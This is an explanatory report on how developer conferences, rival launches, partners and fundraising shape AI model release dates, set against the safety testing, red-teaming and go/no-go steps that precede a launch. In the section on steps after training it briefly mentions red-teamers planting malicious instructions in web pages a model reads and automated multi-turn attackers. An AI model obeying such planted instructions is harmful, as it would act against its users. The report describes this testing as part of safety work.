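# How conferences, rivals, partners and fundraising set the launch dates of AI models

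## How a model gets to launch, and which dates come from outside

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these models and release new ones often. OpenAI alone introduced new models on at least five dates between July and October 2026. A model's launch date is the first day people outside the company can use it. Between the end of training and the launch, the company has to shape the model's behaviour, test it, build safeguards and decide whether to go ahead. How long this takes depends on the test results, so nobody knows exactly in advance. But events such as a conference, a competitor's keynote, a partner's new product or a share sale often set the launch date. If the model isn't ready by then, the company has to move the date, cut the work short or release less than it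 planned.

### The steps after training

While a model trains, the developer periodically saves copies of it, called checkpoints. The first step toward launch is choosing which checkpoint to build on.

After its first training, a model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers next train its behaviour with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards better answers. This stage includes a good deal of safety work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, describes training the model to apply stricter limits for users under 18 and to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. Each round of this training produces new checkpoints, so the version early testers see may differ from the one customers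 get.

The developer then tests whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or carry out AI research on its own. Most large developers have committed to these tests in a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities they look for and what they must do if they find them. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before launch, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which itself evaluates models, lists rules on when to test and conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

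The tests vary enormously in cost. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the industry's own association, describes three approaches:

- A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe. It is mostly automated and takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment checks for a particular skill that experts think stands between a novice and serious harm, such as laboratory technique. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive their candidate model, and longer if they find something.
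- A threat simulation plays through a large part of an attack. Novices might attempt a harmless stand-in for the real task, some with the model and some without, so that the testers can measure how much the model helped. The Forum considers these studies so demanding that they may not be feasible for every model.

None of these tests gives a final answer about what a model can do, because better prompting and tools can later draw more out of the same model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

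The developer also engages red-teamers, who try to make the model misbehave by tricking it into giving forbidden help or by planting malicious instructions in a web page it will read. Software now does part of this work. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, an automated attacker adapted its approach over several turns of conversation, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed.

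Outside organisations do some of the testing, and their results may differ from the company's. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own biological tests of its November 2026 models showed a slight decline at one level, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. The UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular ran separate cyber evaluations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has also agreed to give four evaluators deeper access, covering checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible.

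The test results determine which safeguards the developer needs. Some are trained into the model. Others operate outside it, including automated filters that check requests and answers, limits on who may use which functions, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Developers repeatedly test and adjust these safeguards. For example, OpenAI adjusted the point at which both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after it saw that the models had become easier to trick.

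Employees usually get the model before customers do, and OpenAI now treats this as a formal stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests, which check whether the model stays within its instructions and authority and could block internal use. A period of restricted use followed before more employees got access.

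The system card is the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards; some companies call it a model card. OpenAI described the card for its GPT-5.6 models as "a detailed report of the work we did" to understand and reduce their risks before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, internal use, each category of dangerous capability and the safeguards. It also has a change log, because a card can change after the model is released. In the weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI corrected health-test scores produced by a misconfigured evaluation and rewrote parts of the alignment chapter.

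The last step is the go/no-go decision, in which named people or a committee launch, delay or cancel the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Most of the people who can block a launch therefore also run the business. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* likewise describes a three-stage process (anticipate; evaluate and mitigate; decide) with senior decision-makers involved throughout.

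### What can overlap and what has to wait

These steps overlap heavily. Long before training ends, staff can work out which attacks worry them, write the tests and recruit the experts. During training, they can run quick benchmarks on checkpoints to catch an unexpected jump in ability. Engineers can start on filters that sit outside the model before the model is finished, and staff can draft much of the system card early because it is description. Red-teaming can start early too. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that outside red-teamers for an earlier model, GPT-4o, worked for several months on successive snapshots while the training and safeguards were still changing.

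Early results have limited value, however. The Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about a model before its further training, because the model may have an ability that it can't yet use on request. Developers therefore wait for a near-final checkpoint to run the conclusive capability tests, do the last check that the safeguards hold for that particular model, and produce the figures in the system card. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that OpenAI ran its final rounds of GPT-5 tests on the version it released. If a late finding leads to more training, the developer must decide which tests to repeat on the new checkpoint.

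The testing window is the time between safety testers receiving a near-final checkpoint and the launch. Outside evaluators often get only a short window. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists several evaluations that lasted between one and three weeks. Some developers continue testing after launch while a limited group uses the model, with precautionary safeguards strong enough for the worst result they think plausible.

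### Four meanings of "release"

News reports use "release" for several different events, and a date can bind one of them without binding the others.

A company can announce a model without giving anyone access to it. OpenAI was speaking openly about Astra on 7 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on that day the company paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls. Astra did not launch until 3 September, when customers first used it.

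A preview is an early release that the developer labels as unfinished, often for a limited group. GPT-5.6 began this way in June 2026. OpenAI committed to continue testing during the preview while it worked towards broader availability. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-5.6*, it wanted to learn whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. At that point, according to the same post, only users whom the White House had approved could use the model. Since those users were outside the company, the preview was already a launch.

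In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access first and widens it later. The forum post *Staged release* traces the term to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 over nine months, releasing weaker versions before the full one and using the intervals to look for problems. The term now usually means giving the same model to more and more people, and the intervals can be very short. GPT-6 Astra went first to business customers in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme, with paying ChatGPT users to follow "in the coming days", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. A few days is enough to notice a crash or many complaints, but hardly enough to investigate a subtle fault, repair it and test the repair.

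General availability is release to all ordinary customers without a preview label. The launch of GPT-6.2 came close to this. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that on 17 November both models opened simultaneously to users on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans and to developers through the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. However, OpenAI planned to keep a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests for a smaller, separately approved group.

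Support for releasing models slowly extends well beyond the companies. The Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition, recommends limited, experimental deployment before a developer considers a full one. The benefit depends on whether the developer can reverse the deployment, and on the kind of harm. The Forum points out that a reversible deployment helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, but does much less against sudden, severe damage.

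### Dates from outside

A fixed date is a launch date that is set by something other than the model's readiness and is hard to move. The table shows the usual pattern for each of the four common sources of fixed dates, though a particular contract or a leaked plan can change any of them.

| Source of the date | Who sets it | How early the developer knows it | What moving it costs | Who outside notices a slip |
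|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own event | The developer's management | Months ahead, once it books the venue | Wasted advertising and rehearsals, a thin programme, embarrassment | Attendees and the press, if they expected the model |
| A rival's announcement | The rival | Weeks ahead if the rival has published its event; days or hours if there are only rumours | Attention, and perhaps customers who are choosing between the two; no contract is at stake | Almost nobody, unless the plan leaks |
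| A partner's product | The partner, or both companies in a contract | Months ahead, often longer for hardware | Possible penalties, a damaged relationship, a product on sale without a feature its maker advertised | The partner at once; its customers when the product arrives |
| A financing | The developer with its investors and banks; for a stock market listing, regulators and the exchange also matter | Weeks or months ahead | A lower price or a later deal, if investors were counting on the model | Prospective investors; the wider public mainly in a listing |

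A company's own conference counts as an outside date, even though the company picked the day, because other people make plans around it once they know it. Suppose a developer decides in January to hold its conference in May. In January it can easily change its mind. By late April, thousands of people have tickets and hotel rooms, the advertisements have run, and another team in the company has planned its own product around the new model. A business partner may have signed a contract that names the day. Management can still postpone, but most of the difficulty now comes from commitments that it cannot undo alone.

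The most conclusive tests need a near-final checkpoint, so their results tend to arrive in the last weeks before launch, when the date is hardest to move. In January, the developer could have moved the date with almost no disruption but had little evidence that it needed to.

How firm the date is depends on what has to happen that day. For a keynote or a reply to a rival, an announcement or a preview may be enough. A partner's product leaves less room, because its buyers will expect it to work. Investors may accept a demonstration or may want to see paying customers. Financing dates can also move. OpenAI has pushed its plans for a public listing back to next year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

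A company that launches when the model is ready instead makes the go/no-go decision first and then picks a date, which may be only days away. The safety frameworks assume something like this order. OpenAI's governance framework rules out deployment while the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, unless further safeguards bring it down, and it makes no exception for a launch event that is already booked. The Forum advises developers to leave time in the testing window for unexpected findings.

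Deciding whether a model is ready takes judgment, though. OpenAI says that determining whether a model has reached a danger threshold takes "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Reasonable people can disagree about a borderline result, and a company without a fixed date can settle the disagreement with another week of tests. It still has commercial reasons to hurry, since each week of delay loses revenue and may let a competitor get ahead, but that harm builds up gradually. When a company has a fixed date, missing it does most of the harm at once.

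## Developer conferences and company keynotes

Google holds its I/O conference every May, and OpenAI has held DevDay every autumn since 2023. Both open with a keynote in which executives present new products to developers, reporters and a large online audience. A model that will appear in the keynote has to work some time beforehand, because many people need it to prepare.

### Working back from the keynote

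A company usually publishes the date of its conference months ahead, when the model may still be in training. Management can avoid committing to a launch by not saying what the keynote will contain. In its programme for DevDay 2026, OpenAI described the opening keynote only as "packed with announcements".

Presenters need a version of the model stable enough to rehearse their demonstrations with, and many now give those demonstrations live. At I/O 2025, two Google employees warmed up the crowd by building a to-do app on stage with AI, according to Platformer's *At Google I/O, everything is changing and normal and scary and chill*. Willison (2025), an outside software developer who had helped OpenAI prepare an earlier launch, live-blogged the company's DevDay keynote that October. He wrote that a presenter built an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, and published it during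 the demonstration. Minutes later, he could use it on the conference website. A demonstration like that also requires the surrounding software to work and the servers to be open to the public.

Some outsiders need access to a model before its launch. Willison helped with the launch of GPT-5, which took place on 7 August 2025 and was not part of a conference. A couple of weeks earlier, OpenAI had invited five developers to its headquarters. They signed confidentiality agreements and spent a couple of hours trying the new models while a professional crew filmed them. Business customers also get early versions. Google's announcement of Gemini 3.5 Flash at I/O 2026 described how Shopify was already running the model and how Macquarie Bank was piloting it.

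In the last days before launch, the company typically briefs reporters under embargo, which means they agree not to publish before a set hour. Technical writers finish the documentation, which requires final names, prices and limits. Engineers set aside enough computing capacity. This must have been a large job for 3.5 Flash, since Google made it the default worldwide on launch day in both the Gemini app and AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine.

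Management can drop a model and give its slot to something else without the public knowing, as long as no outsiders have seen it. Once invited developers and customers have tried the model, some outsiders will know if it is dropped, though confidentiality agreements keep most of them quiet. After the press briefings, a withdrawal would probably be reported in the news. Once an executive has named the model and its release month on stage, the public can tell if it is late.

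On the GPT-5 timetable, a company starts to lose the chance to cancel unnoticed about two weeks before launch, when the conclusive safety tests may still be running. If it has doubts then, it can still present the model on the planned day and give people access later.

### Twelve events

The table shows how often companies have done this. The text cites sources for Google's and OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 events. The other rows, and the earlier or later launch dates given for 2025, are based on general knowledge of well-known launches. The list is incomplete and has no 2026 events from Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft.

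| Event | Leading new model on stage | Usable that day? | Earlier or later launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google I/O, 10 May 2023 | PaLM 2; Gemini named as its successor | PaLM 2 yes; Gemini no, still in training | Gemini arrived in December 2023 |
| OpenAI DevDay, 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Yes, as a preview for paying developers | General availability in April 2024 |
| Google I/O, 14 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes, as a preview | The stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro was already out |
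| Microsoft Build, 21 May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, on Microsoft's cloud | Yes | OpenAI had launched it on 13 May |
| OpenAI DevDay, 1 October 2024 | No new flagship | – | o1-preview had launched on 12 September |
| Meta LlamaCon, 29 April 2025 | No new flagship | – | Llama 4 had launched on 5 April |
| Microsoft Build, 19 May 2025 | xAI's Grok 3, on Microsoft's cloud | Yes | xAI had launched it in February |
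| Google I/O, 20 May 2025 | Deep Think, a slower and more thorough mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Only for selected testers | Subscribers got Deep Think in August; an updated 2.5 Pro had launched on 6 May |
| Anthropic's Code with Claude, 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Yes, general availability | – |
| OpenAI DevDay, 6 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro for developers | Yes | ChatGPT subscribers had had it since August |
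| Google I/O, May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash; Gemini 3.5 Pro promised for June | Flash yes, general availability; Pro no | Google dropped the Pro |
| OpenAI DevDay, 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes, but not in ordinary ChatGPT conversations | GPT-6 Astra had launched on 3 September |

Platformer noted that most of what Google presented at I/O in 2025 was still in testing, or would enter it that summer or later in the year. At its own event that year, OpenAI mostly presented things people could use at once, though few were really new. GPT-5 Pro was new only to developers using the API. OpenAI also offered them cheaper voice and image models, and moved its programming tool Codex from preview to general availability. Removing a preview label is an easy way to have news for a keynote, since customers have already been using the product for months.

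### Google I/O, May 2026

Google announced in its launch post, *Gemini 3.5*, that Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available that day to consumers, developers and businesses. Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper ones, but according to Google's own figures this one beat the previous larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on difficult programming and agent tests.

The larger model of the new generation, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was not ready. Google wrote that it was already using the model internally and added, "we look forward to rolling it out next month." Google was stating a hope, and Android Authority's *Gemini 3.5 Flash is here* (2026) reported it as one, but people remembered the month.

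Google did not release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. On 21 July, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Doshi, 2026) presented three other Gemini models. iClarified noted in the headline of *Google Introduces Gemini 3.6 Flash, Flash-Lite, and Flash Cyber* (2026) that 3.5 Pro was "still missing". A user on Google's developer forum started the thread *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?* to complain that the model was about a month late. Another participant, who did not work at Google, guessed that the company could not release anything that failed to compete with the newest models.

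On 30 September, The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reported that Google no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro. Google instead announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially for selected cybersecurity partners and with no public release date. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* concluded that Google had chosen to focus on the next generation. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether 3.5 Pro was unsafe, too weak or overtaken. On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google's customers therefore waited about four months longer than they had expected for a new top model, and Google did not launch it at a conference.

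I/O gave Google a reason to talk about 3.5 Pro early, but did not make it release the model. An audience shown only the Flash version would certainly have asked about the Pro. Google named a month for the release, which created a second public date, and then missed it. The Business Times linked the months of delay to Google falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI. A late model does damage, but Google would have struggled to repair it by launching one that compared badly with rival models.

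### OpenAI DevDay, September 2026

OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, well before DevDay on 29 September. A week after the launch, OpenAI was promoting the model to businesses in *GPT‑6 Astra*. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of problems in its internal safety tests.

Shelving the model may not have left a gap in the conference programme, and there is no good evidence that OpenAI had to find a replacement overnight. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was due to debut in October, after the conference. OpenAI could still have intended to show it on stage and release it later, but on the eve of the event, Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) called it unclear whether a new version of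 Astra would be among the announcements.

OpenAI still presented more than 20 new products and features, according to Scribner (2026) in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*. The biggest for consumers was Dots, an assistant that keeps working in the background. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, so it did not depend on the cancelled version. According to Shivam (2026) in *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, some of the more expensive ChatGPT plans got Dots first, while OpenAI was still testing specialist versions for particular jobs.

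On stage, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs developers a fifth as much as Astra. People could use it the same day through the API and in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office tasks and programming. Schenck (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* that users of ordinary ChatGPT conversations had to wait. An even faster version was to follow within days.

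OpenAI published test results with GPT-6.1 Sol. In one test, built from conversations in which users had caught earlier models making mistakes, 7.7% of its answers contained at least one factual error, down from 11.4% for GPT-6 Sol, according to the Japanese launch report *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (Mynavi News, 2026). Shivam adds that the new model did better than GPT-6 Sol in five of eight safety categories and was also better at exploiting security holes, though not as good as Astra. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they don't show how much time the testers had.

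OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and its successor on 29 September. It would be odd for two versions of the same model to become ready seven days apart if readiness alone had set the dates. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI wanted a new model for DevDay and had one close enough to completion. It may also have released GPT-6 Sol early for customers who found Astra too slow and expensive. Altman said that users had been asking for a faster, cheaper model.

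### Do conferences force launches?

Microsoft presented other companies' models at both Build events in the table, so they say little about when a developer launches its own. The other ten events give the following count, treating models that a company released together as one launch:

- Companies launched six models at the event: PaLM 2, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol.
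- They launched five in the four weeks before it: o1-preview, Llama 4, the updated Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol.
- They only announced three: the first Gemini, Deep Think and Gemini 3.5 Pro. All three were Google's. Deep Think would move to the first group if its selected testers counted as users.

GPT-5 fits none of these groups, because it came out two months before DevDay 2025.

The launches on keynote days are hard to explain as coincidence. If OpenAI's five dates for new models between July and October 2026 had fallen at random, any given day would have had about a 4% chance of being one of them, while any given four-week period would have had about a 70% chance of containing at least one. So when a company that releases models this often launches one during its keynote, the conference almost certainly set the day, but a launch a few weeks before the conference is very weak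 evidence that the conference influenced the timing.

That still doesn't mean the company hurried. It might have finished the model in April and held it until May, in which case the conference gave the safety testers extra time. Without internal schedules or employees' accounts, outsiders can't tell whether a company held a finished model for the keynote or barely finished it in time.

PaLM 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Opus 4 all launched on stage, and each was the best model its maker offered to the public at the time. The most recent of these was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. In 2026, Google and OpenAI each used the stage for a cheaper model, although Gemini 3.5 Flash was a strong one, and launched their flagships on other days. Android Authority dates Gemini 3 to November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 to February 2026, both far from I/O. A company that has something new every few weeks would lose months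 of sales by saving its best model for an annual event.

There is a good argument that a conference sets the date of the announcement but not of the release. Executives have to say something on the day, but they can call the model a preview, limit it to testers or promise it for later. Google has done all three. The first Gemini arrived seven months after Google named it at I/O, Deep Think took more than two months to reach subscribers, and 3.5 Pro never came out. A later release gives the company time to deal with any problems safety testers find.

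The argument fits OpenAI less well. At the four DevDays in the table, it never used the keynote to promise a flagship for later. It offered a model that day, if only as a preview, or relied on one already out. Developers come to these events to build things, which is a reason to have a model they can use that day, though it needn't be the flagship.

The count therefore supports only the claim that a conference often sets the day a nearly finished model comes out, while the company has considerable freedom over which model that is. None of the ten events includes a documented case of a company launching a model it knew was unready because the keynote was due. But such a case would be hard to detect from launch dates, and ten events are too few to rule it out.

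## Launches timed against a rival's announcement

When an AI company publishes the date of its conference, its competitors learn when it hopes to have the press's full attention. They can then time their own announcements to pre-empt, match or draw attention from the company's. Television channels have long done something similar, called counter-programming, by scheduling strong programmes against another channel's big night.

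### Four ways to do it

A developer can pre-empt a rival's event by announcing its own news shortly beforehand. It needs to know the date, which is easy for a public conference, and have something to show. A blog post, a demonstration or a short video may be enough, and the model has to be finished only if the developer wants people to use it that day.

Launching a model within hours of a rival's announcement takes more preparation, because no developer can test a model, write its system card and set aside computing capacity that quickly. A developer that responds with a usable model must have finished this work earlier and then waited, or must have already planned to launch that day. Waiting doesn't shorten safety testing and may even give testers a few more days.

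A company can also draw attention away from a rival's announcement with other news, such as a takeover, a price cut or a big new customer. This news may not involve a new model, but the lawyers need to have finished any contract first.

Bringing a planned launch forward is the only one of the four that necessarily takes time from testing. Suppose testers receive a near-final checkpoint on 1 March and the launch is due on 29 March, which gives them four weeks. If the expected tests and repairs take three weeks, the developer has one week of slack. Moving the launch to 22 March because a rival has an event on the 23rd uses up that slack, although the testers can still finish if they find nothing unexpected. If management chooses 15 March instead, the testers have to drop or compress a week of work. The testing window would stay the same length only if the checkpoint also arrived earlier, and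 a rival's event does not speed up training.

Developers can combine these moves. For instance, a company might learn a rival's date from a leak and rush its own model so that it is ready to launch in response. To outsiders, this looks the same as launching a model that has been ready for weeks.

### Nine cases

The table lists the best-known cases since 2023. Its last column gives the move that the company made if the timing was deliberate.

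| Date | What happened first | What followed | Gap | The move, if deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 February 2023 | Google announced Bard | Microsoft presented its AI version of Bing | Less than 24 hours | Google pre-empted Microsoft |
| 15 February 2024 | Google previewed Gemini 1.5 | OpenAI showed Sora | A few hours | OpenAI answered Google |
| 13 May 2024 | Google posted a teaser for I/O | OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a day before I/O | About 30 minutes | Each pre-empted the other |
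| December 2024 | OpenAI began twelve days of announcements | Google presented Gemini 2.0 | None; the dates overlapped | Google drew attention away |
| 20–21 May 2025 | Google held its I/O keynote | OpenAI announced its purchase of io | One day | OpenAI drew attention away |
| 18 November–11 December 2025 | Google launched Gemini 3 | OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 | 23 days | OpenAI brought a launch forward, or refused to delay it |
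| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex | Less than an hour | OpenAI answered Anthropic |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Hours | OpenAI answered Anthropic |
| 29–30 September 2026 | OpenAI held DevDay | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon | One day | Google answered OpenAI |

Reporters had been expecting an AI version of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, since early January 2023. Microsoft sent an invitation on Thursday 2 February for a briefing on Tuesday 7 February, according to Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*. On Monday 6 February, Google announced Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, which only "trusted testers" could use. Microsoft publicly announced its event within minutes, according to AppleInsider's *Google & Microsoft gearing up for AI chatbot market battle*. Tom's Hardware's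 *Google, Microsoft Fire Next Shots in AI Chatbot Showdown* (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a photograph of himself with Microsoft's chief executive the same day and wrote that he was "excited for the event tomorrow".

AppleInsider also mentions that Google had an event on the Wednesday, with AI in search among the topics. Google could have introduced Bard there but did so two days earlier. This is decent evidence that it wanted to be ahead of Microsoft, though it may also have wanted to build interest in its own event.

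Bard gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in a public demonstration, and Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value. Google denies having rushed. Elizabeth Reid, the vice president in charge of its search engine, was asked about Bard in an American antitrust trial and replied, "I don't think you can make that conclusion." She pointed out that Microsoft's announcement had also contained errors and that the technology was very new. A mistake like Bard's doesn't prove haste, since chatbots made plenty of them in 2023 and still do. But Reid's reply, as Search Engine Land quotes it, doesn't explain why Google chose Monday.

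The evidence is much thinner for 15 February 2024, when Google announced Gemini 1.5 and, within hours, OpenAI announced Sora, which generates video from a written description. The newsletter article *Gemini 1.5* notes that Google was previewing its model with only a limited number of developers and business customers. OpenAI didn't open Sora to the public until December, so neither company needed a finished product that day. The Interconnects article *OpenAI's Sora for video, Gemini 1.5's infinite context* suggested that Google's model might matter far more to how people use AI, but admitted that Sora's videos were the captivating part. Robison (2024), in *OpenAI just shifted the generative AI battle to Hollywood*, covered Sora the same afternoon. The timing was good if OpenAI wanted to take attention from Google, but the only evidence that it wanted to is the gap of a few hours.

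Three months later, OpenAI launched GPT-4o in a livestream it had scheduled for the day before Google I/O. Mann reported in *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI* that Google posted a video of its own voice assistant about half an hour before the stream began. In the clip, someone points a camera at a stage, and the assistant says that people seem to be setting up for a large event. Google didn't immediately respond to a request for comment that Mann sent outside office hours.

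Any company might post a teaser the day before its own conference, so only Google's choice of the half hour before OpenAI's stream needs explaining. If Google had picked a random moment in an eight-hour working day, the chance of landing in that half hour would have been about 6%, so coincidence is fairly unlikely. However, the teaser was only a video clip, so its timing didn't shorten any testing.

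OpenAI had more to gain from the date. In *How OpenAI Stole Google's Thunder*, Malik wrote that he had watched Google's whole keynote twice and couldn't pick out one amazing moment, whereas OpenAI had needed only a short event about one product. He called the comparison unfair because Google was hosting a developer conference, but said the market made it anyway. This helps explain why a company might want to launch the day before a rival's event. A family suing OpenAI later alleged that the company had moved GPT-4o's launch forward to get ahead of Google. If that is true, the launch is also an example of the fourth move.

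In December 2024, OpenAI announced something every working day for twelve days. During the same period, Google presented Gemini 2.0, its first AI agents and Android XR, its software for headsets. BGR's *Will ChatGPT steal Google's thunder again ahead of I/O 2025?* (2025) took this as proof that OpenAI's announcements had made Google uncomfortable, and added that the agents and the headset software plainly weren't ready, since customers still couldn't get them nearly six months later.

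Google may well have announced those products early to have something to say. But OpenAI had filled twelve consecutive working days with announcements, so any weekday Google chose in that part of December would have coincided with one. Google had also released the first Gemini the previous December, so releasing a new generation at that time of year was consistent with its past timing.

OpenAI held no event the day before Google I/O 2025. BGR had wondered whether it would, and concluded in *8 Exciting New Gemini Features You Can't Get With ChatGPT* (2025) that there was no battle for the limelight this time. On 21 May, the day after Google's keynote, OpenAI announced that it was buying io, a hardware company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Because takeovers take a long time to negotiate, OpenAI probably had some choice about the day of the announcement, but much less about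 the month.

### The code red and GPT-5.2

The next case is unusual because people inside the company talked to reporters about the date. Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and put it into its search engine the same day. This step had taken weeks or months with earlier versions, according to Newsmax's *Google Launches Gemini 3, Embeds It to Search* (2025). Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

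On 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including agents and advertising. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, in a passage Fortune (2025) quoted from the news site The Information. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo.

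Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reproduces a Wall Street Journal report from the week of the launch. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, OpenAI executives overruled employees who had asked to delay the release to give the company "more time to make it better". The executives hoped the model would give OpenAI new momentum, especially with programmers and business customers.

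"Better" could equally mean safer, faster or cleverer. The Journal doesn't report that OpenAI skipped a safety test or launched with a known danger. It describes a refusal to postpone the launch but doesn't give the original date. Refusing to postpone isn't quite the same as bringing a launch forward, but either way the people working on the model get less time than they asked for.

OpenAI denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". According to Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025), Simo said the company had been building the model for many months, and selected customers had been trying it for "several weeks". Kahn notes that the model must therefore have been complete before the code red.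 Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that Simo also denied that OpenAI had rushed the release and said that the company works on several versions at a time. She added that the model was safer than its predecessors on nearly every measure.

The early customers' access is good evidence that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in ten days, but weaker evidence about how it chose the release date. Gemini 3 came out on 18 November, just over three weeks before 11 December, so customers who had GPT-5.2 for "several weeks" may have received it after Google's launch. They may also have had an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released. And a company can bring forward, or refuse to postpone, only a model that it has already been working on for some time. Simo and the Journal's sources could therefore all be right. OpenAI might have worked on the model for many months,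 planned to release it around the end of the year, and then decided not to wait another two weeks while Gemini 3 was at the top of the rankings.

The memo is weaker evidence than its name suggests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reported that, according to research chief Mark Chen, the company had declared code reds before when it wanted everyone to concentrate on one goal. According to the Journal, OpenAI had also declared two "code oranges" that year, one over ChatGPT's excessive flattery of users and one over growth. Altman expected to end the code red after releasing another model in January, so he didn't mean it only for GPT-5.2.

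Competition affected OpenAI's work as well as its launch dates. In the memo, Altman told staff to make better use of feedback from users and said that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". Axios reported that the company had moved its planned "adult mode" from December to the first quarter of 2026 because it was still working on telling teenagers from adults. Since OpenAI evidently could postpone launches that month, its decision to keep GPT-5.2's date looks more like a choice than a necessity.

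### Near-simultaneous launches in 2026

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. IBM says Anthropic launched first and OpenAI followed within an hour. The headline of Ropek's *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (2026) gives the gap as only minutes. OODA Loop describes OpenAI's announcement as "timed to land at the exact same moment" as Anthropic's, but it gives the day as Wednesday instead of Thursday, which is a reason not to rely heavily on its account of anyone's intentions.

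OpenAI launched the model along with Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage AI agents, so it can't have prepared the launch in response to what Anthropic published that morning. It may have already planned to launch both that day, had both ready and waited for Anthropic to launch, or learned Anthropic's date some days earlier and hurried. Only in the last case would testers have had less time.

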